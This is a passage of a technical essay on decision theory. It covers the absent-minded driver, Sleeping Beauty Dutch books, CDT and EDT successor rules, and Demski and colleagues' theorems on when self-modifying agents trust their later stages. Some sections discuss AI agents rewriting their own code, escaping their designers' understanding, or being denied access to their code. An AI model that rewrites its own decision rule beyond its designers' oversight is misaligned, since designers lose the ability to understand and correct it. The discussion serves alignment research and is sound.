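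The plan is worth 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3, compared with 1 for always continuing. Both versions of UDT choose c = 2/3, because the driver has only one observation to respond to.

The puzzle arises when he reaches an intersection and reconsiders his plan. Suppose he had no coin and planned always to continue. He now thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so he values exiting at ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the motel is worth to him. He therefore wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed.

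The same thing happens if he has a coin and planned to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he can change c for this intersection and any later one, the new plan is worth

0.6 × (4c − 3c²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3c),

which is highest at c = 1/3. He values this change at 1.8 and keeping his plan at 1.6, although a driver who used c = 1/3 throughout would average only 1. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that computes the driver's policy at each intersection and then offers to replace itself with another. If the program computes the best plan from the bar, he will sometimes want the replacement. The only plan he would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

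This reasoning assumes that if he is already at the second intersection, he followed the old plan at the first. An evidential driver has no reason to assume this. The intersections look the same to him, so his choice now is evidence about what he did earlier as well as about what he will do later.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An evidential driver must still decide what he learns about his trip from being at an intersection. He could say that he learns nothing, because he was certain to reach at least one. The trips then keep their prior probabilities, and he chooses c = 2/3, as he did in the bar. The general rule, which Tewolde and colleagues call generalised double halving, is to discard the courses of events in which the agent would never make its present observation and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

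Generalised thirding instead weights each trip by how many intersections the driver reaches on it. A trip with two intersections then counts twice, and an evidential driver values the plan at

[2 × 4c(1 − c) + 2 × c²] / [(1 − c) + 2c(1 − c) + 2c²] = (8c − 6c²) / (1 + c).

The driver's expected payoff is highest at c = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67. Drivers who follow this plan average only about 1.28.

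The driver counts the second intersection twice when he weights a two-intersection trip by two. As an evidential agent, he infers from his choice what he does at both intersections, so the trip's payoff already reflects both choices.

For a causal driver, the same weighting is correct, because he thinks of himself as choosing at only one intersection. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 elsewhere, and so gives probability 0.6 to being at the first intersection. The two actions are worth

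continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The two options tie, so he is content to toss the weighted coin as planned. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox, because the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict. They hold that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein ask, as an evidential theorist would, what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that changing his mind here is no evidence of what he will do at the next intersection, where everything will look the same.

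Generalised thirding also makes the driver's valuation of the trip rise for no obvious reason. Grove and Halpern, whose argument Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, noted that he values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at more than that when he reaches an intersection. He would therefore turn down an offer at the intersection that he had considered fair when he set out. With double halving, the value stays at 4/3.

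### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's belief about which intersection he has reached is self-locating, meaning that it is about his own place in the world. Philosophers mostly discuss such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

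Suppose that at every awakening she can buy a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. She buys one ticket after heads and two after tails, so in the long run she breaks even at a price of 2/3 of a dollar. The most she will pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Evidential | $0.67 | $0.80 |

The evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, which is the driver's mistake, while the causal halfer doesn't count it at all. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock used this to construct a Dutch book against the causal halfer. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. On Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket that returns 30 after tails, and at each awakening she pays 10 for a ticket that returns 20 after heads. She loses 5 either way. An evidential halfer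 refuses the later tickets, because buying one at each awakening would gain her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are safe from Dutch books in problems of this sort.

Briggs's proof assumes that all of Beauty's awakenings look the same. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops this assumption. His Beauty always wakes on both days, in a coloured room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities:

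- it is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be grey
- it is Monday, and tomorrow's room will be black
- it is Tuesday, and yesterday's room was black

Halfers and thirders agree on these probabilities, because there is exactly one white awakening in each case. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a ticket for 20 that returns 42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a ticket for 24 that returns 33 if it landed opposite. If she buys everything, her gains are:

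| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | 22 | −20 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Beauty buys the Sunday ticket, which has an expected gain of 1. When an evidential Beauty wakes in a white room, she reasons that the colour makes no difference to her decision, so if she buys a ticket here, she also buys one in a black room. Her expected gain from buying is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. She reasons the same way in a black room, and in total she loses 2 for certain. A causal Beauty refuses the later tickets because each costs 24 and has an expected return of only 2/3 × 33 = 22.

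The evidential Beauty considers a biased sample of black rooms. Buying in a black room loses money only when the other room is grey, but she sees white walls and so rules that case out. She therefore counts the profits from buying in black rooms but none of the losses.

She could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable, since we expect someone who is kind to a person on her left to be kind to people on her right too. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. With these bets, she buys if buying in one room raises her probability of buying in the other by more than 1/3.

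The bookmaker needs no special knowledge, since he could sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. The argument also works without amnesia. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one for the white rooms and one for the black, who share a bank account and lose 2 in the same way. He is less confident that a sure loss shows irrationality when two people share it. He also accepts that his argument doesn't apply when the choice is evidence about a lesion or a prediction rather than about another choice.

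Ranking options by their expected gain under the prior prevents the loss. Before she wakes, buying in white rooms and buying in black rooms each have an expected gain of ¼ × (−24) + ½ × 9 = −1.5. Even an agent using UDT 1.0 refuses the later tickets, however strongly it believes the two choices are correlated. Conitzer's bets are therefore an argument against an evidential agent that updates and then treats its choice as evidence about situations it has already ruled out.

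*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) repeats the older defence of halfers, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem and that a halfer who follows EDT avoids Hitchcock's Dutch book. She does avoid it, but she is vulnerable to Conitzer's Dutch book because she follows EDT.

### Can CDT reach the best policy by changing its beliefs?

Since a causal driver does well with the right self-locating beliefs, perhaps a causal agent could do well in Newcomb's problem too. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation inside the predictor, one-boxing gains it an expected ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500, because a simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. Their "ex ante optimal policy" is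 the one that EDT would choose from the prior.

They describe a predictor, or anything else that reflects the agent's policy, by a function from the agent's probabilities of acting to the predictor's. For example, if the agent one-boxes with probability c, a predictor that is 75% accurate fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5c. It behaves as if it tossed a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess at random. Under generalised thirding, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, which is more than enough for it to one-box.

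An exact model of this kind exists when the predictor's behaviour could result from observing a fixed number of independent simulated choices. If that behaviour is merely a continuous function of the agent's policy, Cooper and colleagues can approximate it with more and more simulations, and some sequence of acceptable policies in these models approaches the best ones. If the function is differentiable, so that small changes in the policy have roughly proportional effects, they can construct self-locating beliefs that make every best policy acceptable to CDT. A policy is acceptable if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues also assume that the agent and its simulations randomise independently.

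Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give some probability to being an entity that has made different observations. Without this, CDT could fail in a dilemma between twins merely because their shoes were different colours. They cite Conitzer's case as a sign that EDT can have a similar problem. But the resulting beliefs can be strange, because an agent that can see its own shoes would have to take seriously the possibility that it is the twin wearing the other pair.

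Causal decision theory (CDT) can also accept a poor policy. In an example adapted from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent passes through two junctions that it can't tell apart. It earns 5 if it goes left at the first and right at the second, and stopping earns nothing. A causal agent that expects always to stop sees no benefit in changing its action at just one junction. An evidential agent takes the change to apply at both, so it tosses a coin between left and right, for an expected payoff of 5/4. In a more extreme case from Cooper and colleagues, a woman cooperates with or defects against a twin who imitates her imperfectly. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88 and the worst is to do so with probability 0.36, and CDT accepts both.

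A causal agent may reject even the best policy if it and its simulation can't randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor has simulated it and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. When the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to toss a coin to pick a box, which gains $0.50 on average. When their coins always match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a causal agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3. As long as it gives some probability to being the real agent, it would rather pay for a box.

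Discontinuous predictors also cause trouble. Suppose a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink with any probability above zero. Good wine is worth 1, abstaining 0 and poison −100. The best policy is never to drink, but an agent that expects to follow it also expects the wine to be good, which gives it a causal reason to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no self-locating beliefs can fix this if they give some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that never arise. An agent that ranks whole policies by its prior never drinks, because a policy of drinking with probability x is worth −100x.

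## An evidential agent offered a rewrite of its own decision rule

An agent that can rewrite its own code can control its later choices without contracts or penalties. Before it meets the mugger, it can replace EDT with a rule that pays. It decides whether to do this by applying EDT to the rewrite, as it would to any other act. The result depends on when it can make the rewrite and on what the predictor took into account.

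### Three chances to rewrite

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast on Tuesday and, in the mugging, tosses its coin the same day. On Thursday the agent sees the transparent boxes or, in the mugging, hears how the coin landed and receives any prize. It acts on Saturday. The agent knows the rules from the start and follows EDT, but it gets one chance to rewrite itself, on Monday, Wednesday or Friday.

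In the box problem, the predictor predicts, with an error rate of 0.01, what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was full. The rewrite makes the agent leave the $1,000 if the large box is full. In the mugging, the predictor is perfect, and the rewrite makes the agent pay $10 after heads.

On Monday, the agent expects the predictor to examine whichever decision rule the agent has on Tuesday. It therefore assigns each rule the expected utility that the rule's policy had under the prior, and it rewrites itself in both problems.

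By Wednesday the predictor has made its forecast, but the agent hasn't seen anything yet. If the predictor foresaw the rewrite, for example by running the agent's code through the whole week, including the offer, then choosing to rewrite is evidence of a full box, or of a prize in the mugging. The values are then the same as on Monday. If the predictor considered only what the old rule would do on Saturday, it has almost certainly left the box empty. Choosing to rewrite is then not evidence that the box is full, and it costs the agent $1,000 in the 1% of cases where it is. With such a predictor, the mugging offers no prize after tails, and the new rule still pays $10 after heads.

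On Friday the agent knows what it faces. Installing the new rule after seeing a full box costs $1,000, and installing it after heads costs $10. These are the values of all the options under EDT, in dollars:

| Chance to rewrite | Boxes, keep EDT | Boxes, rewrite | Mugging, keep EDT | Mugging, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11,000 | 990,010 | 0 | 45 |
| Wednesday, predictor foresaw the rewrite | 11,000 | 990,010 | 0 | 45 |
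| Wednesday, predictor considered only the old rule | 11,000 | 10,990 | 0 | −5 |
| Friday, after a full box or heads | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −10 |

An agent may not know which kind of predictor it faces. On Wednesday, it rewrites itself for the mugging if it believes there is a probability above 0.1 that the predictor foresaw the rewrite. For the boxes, a probability of about 1 in 100,000 is enough, because rewriting risks an expected loss of only $10 and might be very good news.

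A causal agent would also rewrite itself on Monday, because the new rule will influence Tuesday's forecast. By Wednesday, rewriting can no longer affect the forecast. If the agent thinks the large box is full with probability q, rewriting loses it an expected $1,000q, and in the mugging it loses an expected $5 whatever the forecast was. The causal agent therefore keeps its old rule on Wednesday, even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite. An evidential agent that accepts the tickle defence does the same, because its choice on Wednesday gives it no new evidence about Tuesday's forecast.

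For CDT, the timing of the coin toss doesn't matter. If the predictor tossed the coin on Tuesday but didn't make its forecast until Thursday, a causal agent would still rewrite itself on Wednesday for the mugging, because it could still cause the prize.

The result depends on which version of the agent the predictor works from. Soares and Fallenstein show this with Retro Blackmail, a variant of their blackmail case. The researcher with the virus has stolen the agent's original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, and the researcher allows for this when predicting the agent's behavior. A causal agent treats the stolen copy as separate from itself. If it expects the copy to keep the old rule, it expects the virus to arrive, and it would then lose $150 million by refusing to pay but only $100 million by paying.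 Soares and Fallenstein say the agent might pay $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse.

An evidential agent treats its own decision about the patch as evidence of what the copy would decide. If the researcher's prediction is right 99% of the time, the agent expects to lose 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million with the patch and 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million without it, so it accepts the patch. Soares and Fallenstein are right that EDT is unstable for reasons similar to CDT's, but here EDT accepts a patch that CDT would pay to avoid.

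### What the agent turns into

The rule that an agent would install in itself is its successor rule. Let h be everything the agent knows when it rewrites itself. If it can install any policy p, it picks the one with the highest value:

EDT: Σ_w P(w | h, I install p) · u(w)

CDT: Σ_w P(w | h, do(I install p)) · u(w)

The evidential formula differs from UDT's only in using the agent's beliefs at the moment of the rewrite instead of its prior. On Monday the agent gives tails a probability of one half. On Friday, after learning that the coin landed heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, so the $100 drops out of the sum. The new agent can still respond to what it learns later, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations, but those acts are chosen using the probabilities the agent had when it rewrote itself.

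The successor of CDT is nicknamed Son-of-CDT. It takes a prediction into account only if the rewrite could have influenced that prediction. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after the rewrite, and two if the predictor used an older copy. Soares and Fallenstein give another example, in which an agent is copied and plays a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent that can rewrite itself before the copying makes itself cooperate, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. If its first chance comes after the copying, it sees no reason to change, even though its preferences are the same, because it can no longer affect what the copy does.

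Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* calls an EDT agent's successor "son-of-EDT". Son-of-EDT tries to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's when the parent rewrote itself. It doesn't cooperate with agents merely because their choices have become correlated with its own since then. It also wants to find out which agents its parent was correlated with, and changes whom it tries to benefit based on what it learns.

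An evidential agent may also rewrite itself to ignore a correlation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a thought experiment called Newcomb's Soda. Each subject drinks one of two sodas, chosen at random, without knowing which. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla. Everyone then chooses one of the two ice creams. Subjects who drank the first soda will receive $1 million, and choosing vanilla earns an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk the first soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the second.

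After drinking the soda, an evidential agent values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. Before drinking it, the agent's choice of a rule is no evidence about which soda it will get. A rule of eating vanilla is worth $501,000 and a rule of eating chocolate $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to make itself eat vanilla. If the agent can't rewrite itself until after the drink, and the soda influences its choice of a rule as strongly as its choice of ice cream, it keeps the rule of eating chocolate.

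### Two agents and one mugger

Suppose two evidential agents have the same utilities and, on Sunday, the same beliefs. One rewrites itself on Monday. The other gets its first chance to do so on Friday, after hearing that the coin landed heads, and rewrites itself then. When the predictor asks both for $10 on Saturday, the agent that changed on Monday pays and the one that changed on Friday refuses.

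The two agents have heard the same things, and both followed EDT until they replaced it. The Friday agent has changed too, and will now pay a mugger who tosses a coin the following week, because on Friday it didn't know how that coin would land. It refuses only if the coin had landed and it knew the result before it rewrote itself.

The two agents would still disagree after talking it over. The Monday agent values paying at $45 and the Friday agent values it at −$10, so neither would accept the other's rule. Demski and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, agents that use UDT have no incentive to change again. Therefore, if the argument for UDT is that evidential agents would choose to adopt it, the argument supports a family of rules, one for each state of belief in which an agent might rewrite itself. These rules can require different actions in the same situation.

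The same thing can happen to an agent whose very first beliefs already include what is in both boxes, a case Meacham (2010) considers in *Binding and Its Consequences*. This agent never expects to gain by leaving the $1,000, so it takes both boxes even with an unlimited ability to bind itself.

### Does wanting a new rule make the new rule rational?

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, notes that EDT and CDT both recommend changing to slightly different theories. He concludes that even somebody convinced of one of these theories might not want to build it into an AI, although they could also leave the rewriting to the AI. Leaving it to the AI is as good as building in the successor rule only if the AI can rewrite itself early enough. For example, an evidential AI that first considers rewriting itself on Friday will not adopt the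 rule its designer would have built in on Monday.

Yudkowsky goes further and thinks a decision algorithm can be shown to be irrational if it is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent using it wishes it had a different one. In Newcomb's Soda, a person who eats vanilla gets the same payoff whether they decided a week earlier or on the spot, so an agent with a good rule shouldn't need to decide in advance. An evidential agent could reply that the early and late decisions provide different evidence. He answers that we should judge by outcomes. If we accept the evidential agent's excuse, we must also accept the causal agent's excuse in Newcomb's problem, that early and late decisions have different effects.

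The soda case has the same weakness as the kitten case, because the statistics about earlier subjects wouldn't hold for followers of EDT. An evidential agent that knew this would eat vanilla without rewriting its decision rule. The case still counts against EDT for agents that know only the general statistics.

Yudkowsky himself gives an example in which wanting to adopt a new decision rule doesn't show that the rule is rational. A superintelligence offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent picks box A because A comes first in the alphabet. Picking it to save the daughter doesn't count. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself would adopt a rule of choosing alphabetically for the occasion.

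He therefore restricts his argument to problems he considers fair, in which an agent's payoff depends only on what it decides, not how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense if the predictor treats all one-boxers alike, but Nozick's original version is not, because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin.

However, the restriction also requires that the payoff depend only on decisions the agent actually faces at some point in the problem. After tails, the mugger's prize depends on what the agent would have done after heads, a decision it never faces. Similarly, an agent may find the large box empty because of what it would have done with a full one, which it never gets to choose. So the argument, as Yudkowsky stated it in 2010, is not an objection to EDT's refusal to pay the mugger, even though an evidential agent would, on Monday, rewrite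 itself to pay.

James Joyce had already defended CDT against the argument, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. In a version of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes the extra $1,000, while Irene leaves it and gets rich. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were the type who leaves it, but Joyce writes that in doing so "she is wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Yudkowsky replies that the predictor gave Irene better options only because of the decision she was going to make, so Rachel needed only to decide differently.

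The reply has some force in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help with the two agents and the mugger. If wanting to follow a rule made that rule rational, it would be rational for one agent to pay and for the other to refuse, even though they have the same evidence and goals. Someone who thinks that only one of them acts rationally needs a reason to trust what an agent wants on Monday over what an agent wants on Friday, and self-recommendation isn't such a reason. On Monday, EDT recommends the rewrite because it has good expected results given the agent's beliefs at that time, but it is a further claim that paying on Saturday is rational too.

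The post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* takes a milder view, calling the desire for a different rule "a bad sign for any decision theory". Meacham takes a similar view and defines the test more precisely than Yudkowsky does. He defines a comprehensive strategy as one that assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, utilities and available acts. Given certain beliefs and utilities, a rule recommends itself if the comprehensive strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

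A decision rule shouldn't have to pass this test from every standpoint. Suppose an agent knows how a coin landed but expects to forget before it can bet. It would prefer its later self to follow a rule that always bets on that side instead of EDT, but this isn't a fault in EDT. Meacham therefore excludes agents that expect to forget things, to change their utilities or to break the rule. Even with these exclusions, EDT fails the test in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

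For CDT he uses Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece determines whether she takes infinitely many, so a causal Eve takes every piece and ends up with −9. She would prefer to follow a rule that stopped after a hundred pieces.

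Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who introduced the apple in 2004, blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. If we accept this excuse, it helps EDT more than CDT. In a 2008 example by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Either way, the Red Sox bet pays a dollar more, so an evidential agent always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. If it could rewrite itself before hearing the prediction, it would always back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents. A causal agent backs the Yankees anyway, but no rewrite can help it in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

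Meacham denies that a decision rule's failures are excused because the agent would do well if it could bind itself. An agent that can bind itself has extra options, so it faces a different problem, and doing well there doesn't make up for doing badly in the original one. The excuse would work if every rule failed without binding, but some rules don't. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should perform the act it would have bound itself to, judged by its initial beliefs and utilities.

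This makes the Monday agent and the Friday agent act alike if they started with the same beliefs, but it does so by having them act on those initial beliefs. Meacham concedes that using an agent's actual first beliefs rather than its last ones seems arbitrary, so he prefers an ur-prior. To people who ask why an agent should act now on old beliefs, he answers that we should accept the theory to the extent that its verdicts seem right.

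Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Cohesive theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. This would be good advice for an agent that could install the whole strategy in itself before setting out. If she can't do that, going to the bar as if she had may be worse than following EDT and staying at home.

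### How early should an agent stop updating?

If rewriting its decision rule takes no resources and isn't itself evidence of a bad outcome, an evidential agent has no reason to wait. The agent can install a policy that copies whatever it would have done anyway, and it can often install a better one. Some people conclude that designers should build the agent to use updateless decision theory (UDT) from the beginning, instead of leaving it to rewrite itself.

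Cole Wyeth argues against this in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025). It sharpens a worry from his earlier post, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, that consistency can conflict with learning. He accepts that capable agents would turn themselves into something like UDT agents, but only for future decisions. He sees no strong reason for them to undo updates they have already made.

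Wyeth's main objection is that the designers know things that the agent's prior leaves open. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.01 to a world that the designers know isn't theirs. The agent would accept a policy that loses as much as $10,101 in the actual world and gains $1 million in the other one, because 0.99 times $10,101 is just under 0.01 times $1 million. Nobody will ever receive that gain. Wyeth calls payments like this a tax to other universes. The tax never goes away, because the agent doesn't use evidence to revise the weights it gives to those universes. If an agent could pay the tax and still outcompete its rivals, he would regard it as a failure of alignment, meaning that it would not serve its designers' goals.

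This is the same disagreement as the one between Monday and Friday, with the designers in Friday's position. Designers choose a policy using their current beliefs, just as an agent does when it rewrites itself, so they will want the agent to use those beliefs as its prior. Wyeth allows that a UDT agent whose prior was nearly identical to its designers' beliefs might be acceptable, but he doubts that there is one objective prior for everybody to share. His argument gives designers a reason not to build an agent with a more ignorant prior than their own, but it doesn't show that such an agent would be making a mistake by its own standards.

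Wyeth wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than their designers. But an agent that can rewrite itself will want to stop sooner. One way to prevent this is to deny it access to its own code, which he thinks is reasonable until it reaches roughly human intelligence. The other is to design an agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself at first, perhaps because its prior makes it cautious or because it trusts only its designers to change its code. Good rewrites may also be hard to find, which would make both methods easier in practice.

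Wyeth suggests that people use a conservative version of UDT that starts from recent beliefs, such as everything one knows now. He admits that people can't bind themselves completely to such a policy and may be tempted to abandon it. He thinks real life contains so few Newcomb-like problems that EDT is an excellent approximation.

The formulas for the successor rules describe the new agent's behavior but not its code. Wyeth suggests in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), which he labels "intuitive speculation", that a short and elegant learning program would rewrite itself into something that looks like noise. One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. Another is that the fairly simple algorithms used to train language models produce enormously complicated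 systems. If he is right, designers who understood an agent's original rule perfectly might be unable to read its successor. His argument is mostly about stored knowledge, and a program full of it could still choose its acts by a simple rule. But the designers would have to infer that rule from what the agent was likely to want when it rewrote itself, so they would need to know when it did so and what it believed at the time.

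## A robot that can rewire itself: when no rewrite is preferred

An agent that replaces EDT on Monday gets a different successor from one that waits until Friday, but in both cases the new rule resembles updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent would gain little if the new rule then led it to change again. The informal reason to think it wouldn't is that a UDT agent already does whatever it would have committed itself to and so, as Wyeth remarks in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, has no need to make commitments or modify itself.

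Demski and colleagues turn this remark into theorems. They say one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer to modify that later stage, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier stages with those properties trust later ones to keep them, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Trust depends on which modifications are available. It can also hold between different agents. They hope eventually to say when people would be justified in trusting an AI system, and when such a system would be content to let people make their own decisions.

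### The soldering iron

Suppose a robot can change its own circuits with a soldering iron. It could also pretend to use the iron, making exactly the same movements but leaving its circuits unchanged. An outside observer couldn't tell the difference.

Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a set of policy-points. A policy-point (o, a) pairs an observation with the action the agent takes in response, and the observation includes everything the agent remembers. Some actions are self-modifying. Each of these has a list, mod(a), of the policy-points it forces on the agent, and a counterpart, â, that looks the same from outside but forces none.

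A self-modifying action a can be removed from a policy p by replacing it with its look-alike and overwriting the rest of the policy with the points in mod(a). The robot then does of its own accord what the soldering would have made it do. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the effective policy, eff(p), which produces the same outward behaviour as p without any rewiring.

Suppose a robot passes a workbench in the morning and hears a doorbell in the afternoon. At the bench, it can solder, pretend to solder or walk past. When the bell rings, it can open the door or ignore the bell. If it solders, it wires itself to open the door. The robot gains 5 units of utility by opening the door and loses 1 by stopping at the bench.

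| At the bench | At the bell | Effective policy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder | Open | Pretend, open | 4 |
| Solder | Ignore | Pretend, open | 4 |
| Pretend | Open | Pretend, open | 4 |
| Pretend | Ignore | Pretend, ignore | −1 |
| Walk past | Open | Walk past, open | 5 |
| Walk past | Ignore | Walk past, ignore | 0 |

In the second row, the robot starts with a plan to ignore the bell, but it opens the door because the soldering overrides that plan.

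The procedure has to end in one definite policy, but it doesn't always. Suppose the robot could solder at the bench to make itself solder at the bell, and solder at the bell to make itself solder at the bench. Removing either action would bring back the other, so the procedure would never end. Demski and colleagues rule out such loops by restricting which actions are available at each observation. They acknowledge that this introduces a notion of time, since a robot can't rewire what it did in the past, although they otherwise avoid time and causation to stay close to the spirit of UDT.

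### When only behaviour matters

UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, picks the policy with the highest expected utility EU(p) under the agent's prior. The first theorem needs one assumption about the world, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness:

if eff(p) = eff(q), then EU(p) = EU(q).

In a fair world, the utility of a policy can depend on what the agent does, but not on whether the behavior comes from its original wiring or a later change. A world that penalizes agents for walking east is fair, since they can walk in another direction, but one that penalizes them for being written in C++ is unfair. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an unfair world could penalize every agent that kept its decision rule, which would give agents a reason to rewrite themselves.

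Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove this, let p be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(p), has no self-modifying actions to remove, so eff(eff(p)) = eff(p). This means p and eff(p) have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness EU(p) = EU(eff(p)), and the policy without self-modification is just as good.

Fairness in this sense covers more problems than Yudkowsky's version, which requires that payoffs depend only on decisions the agent actually faces. Counterfactual mugging counts as fair here because an effective policy includes the agent's responses to observations it never makes.

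A predictor that reads only the agent's old wiring is not fair. Suppose that on Tuesday such a predictor examines how the agent is wired to respond to a full box, with an error rate of 0.01, and that the agent can resolder itself on Wednesday, before it sees the transparent boxes on Saturday. The best policy is to be wired on Tuesday to leave the $1,000, and to resolder on Wednesday so as to take it. Its expected reward is 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,010 for the best policy without resoldering. So a UDT 1.1 agent prefers to rewire itself here. The theorem doesn't apply, because two policies that behave alike get very different rewards. An agent wired from the start to take the $1,000 would behave the same way without resoldering, but would expect only $11,000.

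Where the theorem does apply, it allows ties. If stopping at the workbench had no downside, soldering would be as good as walking past and opening the door, and the robot might well solder. This would do no harm, since the robot would still open the door.

A more serious limitation is that the proof hardly uses UDT, since it never relies on the agent picking the best policy. An agent that picked the policy with the lowest expected utility would have no strict preference for rewiring either, because the worst policy is also exactly as bad as its effective version. The result shows that an agent that ranks whole policies by any single standard has no reason to change its wiring in a fair world.

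The theorem also does not show that agents with other rules would become UDT agents. It applies to both the successor that an evidential agent would install on Monday and the one it would install on Friday, so each would keep its own rule, even though they disagree about paying the mugger. An agent with a badly mistaken prior would also see no reason to change, because it evaluates every proposed change using that same prior.

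Another reason Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result is that UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in a single calculation, so there is no later decision-maker for the agent to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation before each action, it isn't reasoning about another mind. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses its response to each observation separately and may be unsure how it will respond to the others.

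### Trusting a later decision

UDT 1.0 ranks the available responses to an observation o by EU(o → a), the expected utility under the prior given that the agent's response to o is a. Let p* be the policy that the agent actually ends up with by choosing this way. The second theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination:

if EU(p) ≥ EU(p*), then EU(o → p(o)) ≥ EU(o → p*(o)) for every observation o.

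In other words, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers that response alone. Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

Suppose the robot strictly preferred a self-modifying action at some observation o. Then p*(o) would be that action. By Policy Fairness, eff(p*) is as good as p* overall, so by Policy Coordination, eff(p*)'s response to o must look at least as good as p*(o). But that response involves no self-modification, so the robot did not strictly prefer the self-modifying action.

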